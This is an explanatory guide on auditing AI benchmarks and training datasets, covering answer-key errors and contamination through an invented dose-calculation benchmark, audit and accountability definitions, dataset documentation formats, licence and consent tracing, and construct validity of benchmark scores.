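# Auditing AI Benchmarks and Datasets, and Using the Findings to Hold Developers Accountable

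## What benchmarks, datasets, audits and accountability are

Developers train AI systems on datasets, which are collections of text, images, code or other examples, and measure the results with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. Both datasets and benchmarks contain faults. Some test questions have wrong official answers, some programming tasks have no valid solution, and large web datasets contain private or demeaning material that nobody noticed during collection. An audit compares a benchmark or dataset, or a claim about one, with a stated standard to find such faults. Accountability concerns whether anyone then repairs the fault or withdraws the claim, which depends largely on who can make the developer answer for it.

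### From dataset to score

Training data is the data a developer uses to adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the examples, while test data is held back from training and used only to measure the model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, defines a test dataset as distinct from the training data, with entries that typically pair an input with the desired output. The same dataset can end up being used for both purposes. For example, a quiz on a public website can enter a training collection years after a benchmark maker copied it into a test. The model has then seen the questions before being tested on them, a problem called contamination.

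Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, divide the making of a dataset into requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance, and propose a document for each stage. They explain that such documents are often poor or missing because, once a dataset becomes a shared benchmark, researchers compete over models and take the data for granted.

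DoseCheck, an invented example, is a benchmark of 200 questions on medicine doses that a university group copied from old nursing exams. In item 117, a doctor prescribes an 18 kg child paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram, the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml, and the question is how many millilitres to give. The child needs 18 × 15 = 270 mg and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, so the answer key, the response scored as correct, is 11.25.

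To test a model, an evaluator sends it the question, usually with instructions on format, and collects the response. A grader then decides whether the response passes. DoseCheck's grader is a short program that takes the last number in the response and compares it with the key; elsewhere the grader may be a person or a second AI model. "11.25 ml" passes. "About 11.3 ml" fails, though a nurse with an ordinary syringe could hardly tell the two doses apart. The score is the share of items that pass:

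score = items passed ÷ total items

Model A passes 174 items (87%) and Model B passes 170 (85%). The university group posts both scores on a public ranking, called a leaderboard, with Model A first.

Now suppose that six of the 200 keys are wrong. On five of them, A gave the same wrong answer as the key and B gave the right one. On the sixth, B matched the wrong key and A was right. With the keys corrected, A loses five passes and gains one, for a total of 170, while B gains five and loses one, for a total of 174. The ranking reverses even though 97% of the original keys were right. The example is contrived, but contamination could produce a similar pattern, because a model that has memorised a benchmark's keys will reproduce the wrong ones too.

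Small errors of this kind matter because people now use scores to make decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how scores on that set of software-engineering tasks became a standard figure in announcements of leading models, and how tracking such abilities informs the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, put the share of broken tasks in the successor at about 30% and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Developers also rely on scores when they allocate funding and research effort, according to Stanford University's (2025) account of its researchers' work on benchmark errors.

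Buyers and regulators now use benchmarks too. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget director, Russell Vought, required US federal agencies to request summary documents on the model, system or data when buying a language model. Those documents often include benchmark scores, and agencies may ask for further scores on bias, honesty or accuracy. In March 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) that its AI centre would help the government's purchasing agency develop evaluation methods. European law goes further, because a benchmark result can help determine a developer's legal duties. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which assessors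 may establish with "indicators and benchmarks". The Act also presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### What makes something an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process", as quoted by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). The auditor gathers evidence and judges how far the subject of the audit meets the audit criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists published standards, an organisation's own policies and legal requirements among the possible criteria. For DoseCheck, the criterion might be the national formulary (the official reference book on medicines) or the makers' own promise that two nurses checked every key.

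This comparison with a criterion separates an audit from an ordinary evaluation of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises AI systems and the organisations behind them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both. Running Model A on DoseCheck is an evaluation. It mainly measures what the model can do, and it produces a score of 87% on the assumption that the answer keys are correct. An auditor of the benchmark works with the same questions but examines the keys and the grader. An auditor of the developer's press release checks whether the 87% came from all 200 questions, on the first attempt, with the published grader.

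Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count a study as an audit only if the auditor is operationally distinct from the team that built the system, the study has a concrete target, and it aims, at least implicitly, at accountability. This excludes papers on fairness in the abstract. A study of a named training or benchmark dataset can qualify, but they class such studies separately as "data audits" because the methods tend to differ from those for testing products.

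Actual practice is looser than any of these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies it covered referred to an established standard or certification, and that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. The review concerns whole systems rather than datasets, but the lack of a standard is just as much a problem for benchmark auditors. They will often have to write their own, and should do so before looking at the data so that they don't adjust their definition of a defect to fit what they find.

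### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

In an internal audit, the developer examines its own work. In a contracted audit, it hires an outside party to do so. In an independent audit, the auditor has no contract with the developer. Researchers don't use consistent names for these arrangements. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a firm that the developer hires an external auditor, while Birhane and colleagues call the same firm internal. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that others might call it a third party, but they don't count its work as external oversight because the developer pays it.

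| Who audits | Cen and Alur | Birhane and colleagues | Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Internal | Internal | First party; internal oversight |
| A firm the developer hires | External | Internal | Often "third party"; internal oversight |
| An outsider with no contract | Third party | External | External oversight |

A customer who audits a supplier fits none of the three rows. ISO, like Raji and colleagues, calls this a second-party audit. A hospital would be doing one if it checked DoseCheck scores before buying Model A.

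It is safest to classify an audit by who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication, rather than by its label. A company's own staff can see what outsiders cannot, but they answer to the company. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Independent auditors choose their own targets and methods, but Birhane and colleagues observe that they struggle to obtain information and are vulnerable to corporate retaliation. Internal audits can still be useful. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, then later declared the benchmark increasingly contaminated and stopped relying on it.

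### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a court, a parliament, an inspector or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the explanation and pass judgement on it, and the actor may face consequences. AI researchers have since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the loose sense of openness or good conduct in which people often use the word.

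Scholars disagree about whether the last element belongs in the definition, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it can take forms other than a fine, such as a veto or a ruined reputation. It can also come from someone other than the forum. Many public audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot punish it, so they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

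Suppose a pharmacist finds DoseCheck's six wrong keys and posts them on a personal website. The developer of Model A is the obvious actor, since it advertises the 87%, but no particular forum has received the finding. The developer has no duty to reply, and if it stays silent, nobody in particular is in a position to ask again. Readers may think less of the company, or may never see the post. This is transparency, which Bovens treats as an important but insufficient precondition of accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

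A contract can supply the elements of accountability that the pharmacist's post lacks. Under the US procurement rules that Vought issued, the vendor is the actor and the purchasing agency is the forum. The vendor must supply documents, and the agency can ask for more. The agency should also write the key requirements into the contract as material to payment, so that it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure. This arrangement has all of Bovens's elements. However, the standard consists of two principles, on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so a wrong benchmark score would presumably matter only if it affected compliance with one of them.

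Public findings sometimes work without such mechanisms. Raji and colleagues describe how NIST's regular tests of facial recognition missed demographic differences for years until an outside audit, Gender Shades, prompted a change. But Birhane and colleagues surveyed audits by academics, journalists, law firms, regulators and others, and concluded that only some led to the accountability outcomes the auditors wanted.

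One complication in Bovens's account that applies fairly strongly to datasets is the "problem of many hands". An exam board wrote item 117, a student typed in the answer key, the university group published the benchmark and the developer put the score in an advertisement. Each can blame another. Bovens notes that courts and inspectors often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account, so they don't have to identify the individual at fault. An auditor can help by naming the organisation that made the claim being tested.

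The other complication is that people harmed by a faulty system may not belong to any forum. The child who receives the wrong dose has no contract with the developer. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party beside actor and forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. This is an improvement for datasets, because the people in the photographs or text rarely buy the model.

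### Choices an auditor makes first

Suppose the hospital has to choose between Model A and Model B and asks the pharmacist to check DoseCheck. The pharmacist first has to decide which claim to check, because each needs different evidence. DoseCheck's makers claim that the answer keys are correct. The developer claims that A scored 87%, that its training data did not include the questions, and perhaps that the score shows A can help nurses with doses. This last claim concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure, and it could be false even if every key were correct. It makes sense to check the keys first here, because a handful of wrong ones could reverse the ranking of the two models.

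The pharmacist next needs a standard for what counts as a correct key. If the key must match the formulary's arithmetic exactly, item 117 is sound. If it must be a dose that a nurse can measure, the grader is defective because it fails a model for answering 11.3. Both standards are defensible, but they give different defect counts for the same benchmark, so the pharmacist should publish the standard with the count.

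How precise the audit must be depends on who will act on it. The hospital is looking at a gap of two percentage points, or four items, so it needs an audit that can detect a handful of bad answer keys. The university group needs the item numbers to make repairs. Cen and Alur make the stakes explicit by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the benchmark is sound, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold then determines how often a sound benchmark fails and how often a bad one passes. A benchmark's makers will probably presume it is sound, but a hospital buying for a children's ward has good reason to presume it is not.

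The pharmacist's access limits all of these choices. The pharmacist can check the keys with only the questions and keys, but needs the grader's code and a batch of real responses to check the grader. Confirming the 87% requires the developer's prompts and outputs, or at least the ability to run Model A. Cen and Alur regard being able to run the model, known as "black-box" access, as the minimum for auditing an AI system. The auditor chooses the queries and sees the outputs, but not how the system works inside. Cen and Alur concede that this access cannot establish what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

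Proving directly that DoseCheck stayed out of the training data would require access to that data, which companies seldom disclose. Birhane and colleagues report that many data audits therefore examine open datasets and try to generalise to the industry. Such an audit can be excellent evidence about the open dataset, but it is weaker evidence about a commercial model. How much weaker depends on how similar the open dataset is to the model's training data, which outsiders usually cannot find out.

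An auditor can at least record what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of leading AI companies on a scale of four "assurance levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider this not yet feasible. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, because systems change and findings become outdated. For the pharmacist, this means recording the versions of DoseCheck and Model A, the date of the test, and which facts came from the developer's word alone.

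## Checking documentation and provenance

Much of what an auditor takes on trust comes from the makers' own statements about their data. These statements are also the easiest thing to examine, so they are the practical place to start. The auditor tries to establish the data's provenance (where it came from, who changed it on the way and on what terms) and notes which parts of that history someone else could confirm.

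### The questions in a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known template for documenting a dataset. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The template's questions fall into seven groups and are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Dataset makers should read all of them before collecting data, while they can still change the plan.

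The motivation questions cover the dataset's purpose, creators and funders. An auditor can compare the original purpose with the present use. DoseCheck's questions, for example, came from exams for student nurses, so its makers would have to explain why a good mark means the same thing for a model as it does for a student. The funder matters too, especially if it sells one of the models on the leaderboard.

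In the composition section, makers state what each entry represents, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and what errors or duplicates they know about. From the answers, an auditor can discover that the stated count doesn't match the files, or that a group of people is missing from the sample. Makers also have to say whether the dataset depends on outside resources. If it consists of web links, as the image collection LAION does, two people who download it a year apart may get different data.

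The questions about data collection can expose missing consent, unpaid or unqualified workers, and outdated material. Gebru and colleagues ask both when the data was collected and when it was created, so that a recent crawl of old news isn't mistaken for new text.

Processing can introduce its own faults. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reports that the widely used Adult dataset, drawn from a 1994 US census survey, caps capital gains at $99,999 to protect people's identities. A researcher who didn't know this would take $99,999 for a real amount. Dataset makers should also say whether they kept the raw data, because without it an auditor often can't tell a collection error from a cleaning error.

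The last three groups concern what happens after release. Under uses, makers list tasks the dataset should not be used for. Leaving this blank makes it easier for a developer to defend almost any use. Under distribution, an auditor compares the makers' licence with any restrictions from the people who supplied the data, because makers can't grant rights they don't have. The maintenance questions cover a contact, a list of known errors and what happens to old versions. If the university group corrected DoseCheck's six wrong keys without changing the version number, scores from before and after the correction would look comparable when they were not.

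An early draft also had a section on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues deleted it after product teams at two technology companies tended to avoid answering it. They spread its questions across the other groups and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. An auditor can check factual answers more easily than a dataset maker's opinion of whether it complied with the law. Gebru and colleagues also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

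### Alternatives to datasheets

Instead of a datasheet, an auditor will often find one or more other kinds of document. Data statements are for language data and describe the people who spoke, wrote or annotated it. Dataset nutrition labels are mainly numerical. Data cards are structured summaries that Gebru and colleagues call a lightweight version of a datasheet.

All of these suit a reader with one dataset to consider. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, point out that developers now train on hundreds of datasets, and written descriptions of that many are hard to combine. Croissant, a format from the engineering consortium MLCommons, addresses this by putting the documentation in a file that software can read. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have such a file. Version 1.1 can link each file or record to its sources and processing steps.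 It also has tags for permitted uses, so a program can check whether a proposed use is allowed, though only against the terms that somebody entered.

An extension called Croissant-RAI (for "responsible AI") covers annotation, bias and other topics closer to those in a datasheet. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 properties, of which 19 accept ordinary text. Software can therefore find the entry on bias but can't readily evaluate its content.

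| Format | What makers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers on the whole life of a dataset | Proof of the contents; a structure that software can search |
| Data statement | Language variety, speakers, annotators and setting | Most of what matters for images or tables; little on licences or upkeep |
| Nutrition label | Distributions of variables and relations between them | Reasons, consent and other facts that numbers don't capture |
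| Data card | A short structured summary | Whatever the makers cut for brevity |
| Croissant | Files, fields and licence; in version 1.1, also origins and permitted uses | Known biases and limits, unless makers add the extension |
| Croissant-RAI | Collection, annotation, biases and limits | Separate properties for consent and ethical review; any test of accuracy |

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to reflect as they write. Mahari and colleagues generate "provenance cards" automatically so that documentation can keep up with the number of datasets. For auditors, provenance cards are better for tracing sources across a large collection, while datasheets are better for learning why creators made a decision.

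### What makers disclose in practice

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, measured how much of this information users get. They reduced the datasheet questions and some related proposals to 39 fields, then read the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI. They marked each applicable field 1 if the information was present and 0 if it was absent. Very few datasets scored above 50%.

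Makers documented the uses of their datasets far more often than their history. Of the 100 dataset pages, 95 described tasks for which people had already used the data, but only 19 gave the period of collection, two named unsuitable uses and one mentioned an ethical review. None had a list of corrections. Of the 38 datasets about people, two included information on consent.

A blank field does not necessarily mean that someone concealed the information. Rondina and colleagues found information on missing values on all 25 OpenML pages and none of the 25 Hugging Face pages, a difference they attribute largely to the sites' templates. They also read only the download pages, so they counted information as absent if it appeared only in an accompanying paper. The results are fairly old, since the study first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, and choosing popular datasets favoured older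 ones.

Fabris and colleagues divide such problems into opacity, where the makers documented the dataset poorly, and sparsity, where the information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. Together these form a "documentation debt", which grows as people in a research field keep building on data they don't understand. To reduce it, Fabris and colleagues examined more than 500 papers on algorithmic fairness and wrote short descriptions of over 200 datasets.

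Their most striking case is German Credit, a set of bank loans from 1973 to 1975 that appeared in 35 of the papers. Many researchers used it to test whether an algorithm treats men and women equally. The original documentation had a single code for sex and marital status, but one value covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it. A corrected version appeared in 2019, yet researchers were still extracting "sex" from the old one years later. A completeness check would have missed the fault because the field did have a description, although it was wrong.

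### Tracing licences and consent

Mahari and colleagues compared licence labels with the original sources for 1,858 text datasets that developers use to refine language models. For each dataset, they collected every licence listed on hosting sites and in papers, then looked for a licence that the creators had attached to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. If they found several, they applied the strictest conditions.

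Hugging Face had no licence for 69% of the datasets. The manual search reduced the share without a licence to about 30%, so much of the gap was what Fabris and colleagues call sparsity. Mahari and colleagues also report that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive in 27% of cases, but their count treats a blank as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. A clearer and more serious error affected fewer datasets. Of the 432 that Mahari and colleagues classed as restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use. They suspect that contributors often mistook the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

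Even a correct licence label may not establish that a dataset can be used freely, because its creators may not own the text they collected. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) therefore traced three large training collections back to the websites behind them. The study examined about 14,000 web domains, using archived pages to track changes in each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file in which the site's owner tells automated crawlers what to leave alone.

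By April 2024, robots.txt files fully barred at least one AI-related crawler from sites that had supplied over 5% of the text in C4, one of the three collections. For C4's largest and most important sources, the figure was over 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, and they often conflicted with the robots.txt files. C4's makers used a crawl from April 2019, and most of the robots.txt restrictions appeared after mid-2023, so these figures are not evidence that they ignored a refusal. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether the earlier lack of restrictions amounted to consent. An auditor should check the robots.txt files and terms of service that were in place on the date of collection, which web archives often make possible.

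Tracing fails if a model's developer doesn't name its training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face had their training datasets listed in the site's metadata. For the rest, an outsider has little to trace unless a law obliges the developer to publish a summary. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a licence audit with the same limitation, leaves open whether developers who disclose their data follow licences better or worse than those who don't.

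### Scoring benchmarks against a checklist

A benchmark needs more documentation than a dataset, because users also depend on its code and scoring. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on its scores. They considered an average score of 10 reasonably good.

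The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes the code that lets others repeat the results. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy script for reproducing their published scores. Fourteen had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. The hospital in the DoseCheck example would need that measure to decide whether a two-point gap between models is real.

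MMLU, a widely reported multiple-choice test of general knowledge, received the lowest quality score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers had been announcing results on both without mentioning this difference.

The scores are useful for finding missing material, but they are not very precise. All criteria have equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as the involvement of subject experts. Reuel and colleagues concede that a developer could raise a score by picking the easy criteria, but argue that the benchmark would still improve. They did not assess construct validity, which they say would need experts in each field.

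### Box-ticking and self-description

The main objection to documentation is that the party under examination writes it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose a dataset's makers to legal risk if they answer honestly, which gives the makers a reason to be vague. If datasheets become compulsory, makers may fill in the form and change nothing else.

In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, required Croissant metadata files with dataset submissions but left the responsible-AI extension optional, and NeurIPS reports that few authors used it. For 2026 it made a minimal set of the extension's fields compulsory. A validator checks that the files are complete and correctly formatted, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers still have to check accuracy,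 and 11% of the 155 who replied to the 2025 survey had not inspected the datasets directly.

A wrong entry can easily get through such a check. Jain and colleagues illustrate their format with ROOTS, a huge multilingual text collection. The entry under biases looks valid, but it describes safety ratings "for each conversation", and ROOTS is not a set of rated conversations. The text seems to belong to another of their examples, DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations.

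Their DICES entry is much better. The makers recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for poor work, and the breakdowns by gender, age and ethnicity each add up to the remaining 104. An auditor can check these totals in a minute and can ask for the records of the 19 removed raters.

Hutchinson and colleagues answer the objection with practices from software engineering. They want people to write the documents during the work and to give each one a named owner. The requirements document records who needs the data, for what, and which properties it must have. The design document explains the trade-offs, including the alternatives that the team rejected. During collection, a diary records why people made their choices. Testers later compare the result with the requirements and look for harmful uses that nobody foresaw. A maintenance plan covers how the team will find and fix errors. They argue that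 a team that can neither maintain a dataset nor accept the risks of neglecting it should not create it.

The dates on documentation help an auditor most. Suppose the DoseCheck team wrote, before entering any questions, that two nurses must check every answer key. If only one nurse checked item 117, the team failed its own standard and can't easily redefine it afterwards. Hutchinson and colleagues would also reverse the usual presumption and treat datasets as "guilty until proven innocent".

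This practice addresses the concern about box-ticking well, but it only partly addresses the concern about self-description, because the developer's staff still write the records and an independent auditor may never see them. Hutchinson and colleagues say that the costs and benefits of this documentation need more empirical study. The practice also can't recover decisions that nobody recorded at the time.

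### An invented datasheet

WardTalk is an invented training dataset about medicine doses. This is an extract from its datasheet:

| Group | Makers' answer |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To improve AI answers to nurses' questions. A research grant funded the work. |
| Composition | 12,400 question-and-answer pairs: 6,100 from Forum A, 4,200 from Forum B and 1,900 from Forum C. |
| Collection | We collected public posts in March 2024. |
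| Processing | Experts removed incorrect answers. We deleted usernames. |
| Uses | Training and testing medical assistants. |
| Distribution | MIT licence. |
| Maintenance | Contact the project team. |

Every group has an answer, so this documentation might score well on a simple completeness check. But the three forums supply only 12,200 pairs, which leaves 200 without a source. DoseCheck also has 200 questions, so the auditor should compare them with the unsourced pairs straight away. If they match, any model trained on WardTalk has already been trained on the benchmark.

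The answer on collection shows that the posts were public, but not that forum members consented. The auditor can look up archived copies of each forum's robots.txt file and terms from March 2024. The licence is also doubtful, because MIT is a software licence and may cover only the project's code. The forum members who wrote the posts may never have given the team permission to license them.

The processing answer is too vague to test. The auditor needs to know who the experts were, which formulary they used and how many answers they removed. The auditor should also ask for the raw posts to check a sample of the experts' decisions. Deleting usernames may not anonymise the posts, since a nurse who mentions a small hospital and an unusual case could still be recognisable. The makers also recommend the same pairs for training and testing without saying how to split them.

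The auditor can report the arithmetic error immediately, since the datasheet contradicts itself. But the lack of consent is only a suspicion, because the team may have permissions it didn't mention. The auditor should ask for them and record the date of the request.

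## Testing whether a benchmark measures what it claims

The broadest claim a developer might base on its DoseCheck score is that Model A can help nurses with doses. That claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which takes more judgement to check than a licence does, because nobody can look up how helpful a model is and compare that with its score.

### From concept to claim

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply social scientists' measurement methods to computing. They distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure for measuring it from things people can observe. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is a simple way to operationalise it, but income would understate the status of an artist with a fortune and a tiny salary.

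*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the process into more steps. Researchers start with a background concept, which is everything people understand by a term. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and use the instrument to take measurements. In a benchmark, the instrument is mainly a task and a metric, and people then make claims based on the score.

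For DoseCheck, the background concept is competence with medicine doses, which an experienced nurse would say includes noticing that a prescription is dangerous. The defined construct might be working out the volume to give from a written prescription. The task is 200 exam questions, and the metric is the share of responses whose last number matches the key. The definition leaves out noticing dangerous prescriptions and the metric leaves out sensible rounding, but the claim that A "can help nurses with doses" implies that A can do both.

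Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without first defining the concept in writing. A written definition lets nurses object to what the benchmark covers without reading its code. It also helps an auditor tell a bad definition from a bad implementation of a good one.

More questions don't solve the problem. Jacobs and Wallach use height to illustrate a simple measurement model:

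measurement = true value + error

If the errors are random and centre on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. But on dating websites men overstate their height more than women do, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. Similarly, 20,000 DoseCheck questions without a dangerous prescription among them would give a very precise score, but it wouldn't measure how a model handles dangerous prescriptions.

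The auditor should also repeat the measurement before interpreting it. Jacobs and Wallach describe a teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which is more than any plausible change in teaching could explain.

### Four kinds of validity and how to check them

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The table covers the four that an auditor can test most easily. The other three are whether results look plausible, whether they support known hypotheses, and what happens when people use them.

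| Validity | Meaning | A check on DoseCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the relevant parts of the construct and little else | Nurses list the dose problems they meet before seeing the items, then sort the items into that list and look for gaps |
| Convergent | Scores agree with sound measures of the same construct | Run the same models on a separately validated dose test and compare the rankings |
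| Discriminant | Scores follow measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs are related | Compare the scores with those on a reading test, and reword the questions to see whether scores change |
| Predictive | Scores predict relevant outcomes outside the benchmark | Nurses use each model in simulated shifts, and the auditor compares their errors with the models' scores |

Eriksson and colleagues describe a content check that compared clinicians' stated needs with existing medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none existed for the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted.

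A convergent check can miss flaws that both measures share. COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, treats a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, although all of them miss undetected crimes and include false arrests. A second benchmark copied from the same nursing exams would also be a poor check on DoseCheck.

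To test discriminant validity, the auditor should write down the correlation they expect before calculating it. Eriksson and colleagues report research showing that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer could present gains in general capability as progress on safety. Some correlation might be legitimate, since a model that understands instructions better may also follow safety rules better.

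An auditor who suspects that a model relies on an irrelevant cue can remove the cue and test again. In another case from Eriksson and colleagues, a model seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting the chest drains doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

Predictive checks need an outcome that the benchmark's makers didn't already use. Jacobs and Wallach discuss US health systems that predicted patients' future costs to decide who needed extra care. Unequal access to care had affected past spending, so Black and white patients with the same predicted costs had different levels of health, and even perfect cost predictions would not have fixed this.

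### Whether a finite test can represent general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can have content validity for general ability, such as general vision or language understanding, because any dataset is finite and reflects the setting in which people made it. They compare such benchmarks to the museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired their title. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but when Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he is back outside.

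ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images, and GLUE is a group of language tasks. If they represented general abilities, one would expect their makers to have chosen the contents systematically or from a theory of the ability. GLUE's makers instead collected 30 proposals, partly by asking colleagues informally, and filtered them by practical criteria such as licensing and how much room models had to improve. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose. About 45% of the images in one version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India.

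People still treat the scores as signs of general progress. In 2021, Microsoft called a result on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues don't think a larger dataset would solve this problem. They accept that GLUE can show whether a model generalises across the tasks it contains, but they recommend keeping benchmarks for well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities with other methods, such as error analysis and tests designed to make a model fail.

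A poll of 1,000 people can represent an electorate because pollsters know who the voters are and can sample them fairly. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up general ability, so the argument against benchmarks that claim to measure it is much stronger when based on sampling than on finite size alone. An auditor can ask a benchmark's makers what population of tasks they had in mind and how they sampled it.

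A narrow test can predict wider performance without covering it. For example, a vocabulary test may predict school marks even though it contains no chemistry. Researchers check whether benchmarks can do the same by using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

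Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, obtained a similar result from 96 recent model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. This is good evidence that a model's rank on one benchmark strongly predicts its rank on another.

Correlated benchmark scores are weaker evidence of a single underlying ability if newer or larger models improve at nearly everything, because the scores can then rise together even when the benchmarks depend on different skills. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor underlying the scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard seemed to stand in for model size. Kearns's statistical model, which separates size from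 capability, predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than existing methods based on size.

Zhu also tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something distinct. They did not form their own factor, but three factors predicted their scores modestly better than one, reducing the squared error by about 4% of the scores' variance. When Zhu used prediction methods built on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three. The two tests of validity therefore gave different results on the same data, and an auditor should say which test a conclusion relies on.

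*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that one capability number predicts most scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A single capability number could therefore hide weak vision from a buyer who needs a model to read X-rays.

All of these studies predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and the reply is weaker outside benchmarks. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that rankings of AI agents by overall score do not carry over to unfamiliar settings, citing competitions in which the order changed between public and hidden tests. Patel proposes ranking systems by how well their order on known tasks predicts their order on new ones. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments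 in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases show that good scores don't guarantee reliable usefulness, but they can't establish how common such failures are.

The reply therefore justifies using narrow tests to sort models roughly, but not calling the result general ability. It also gives little help to a hospital choosing between two models whose scores differ by two points.

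### How often benchmark makers test validity

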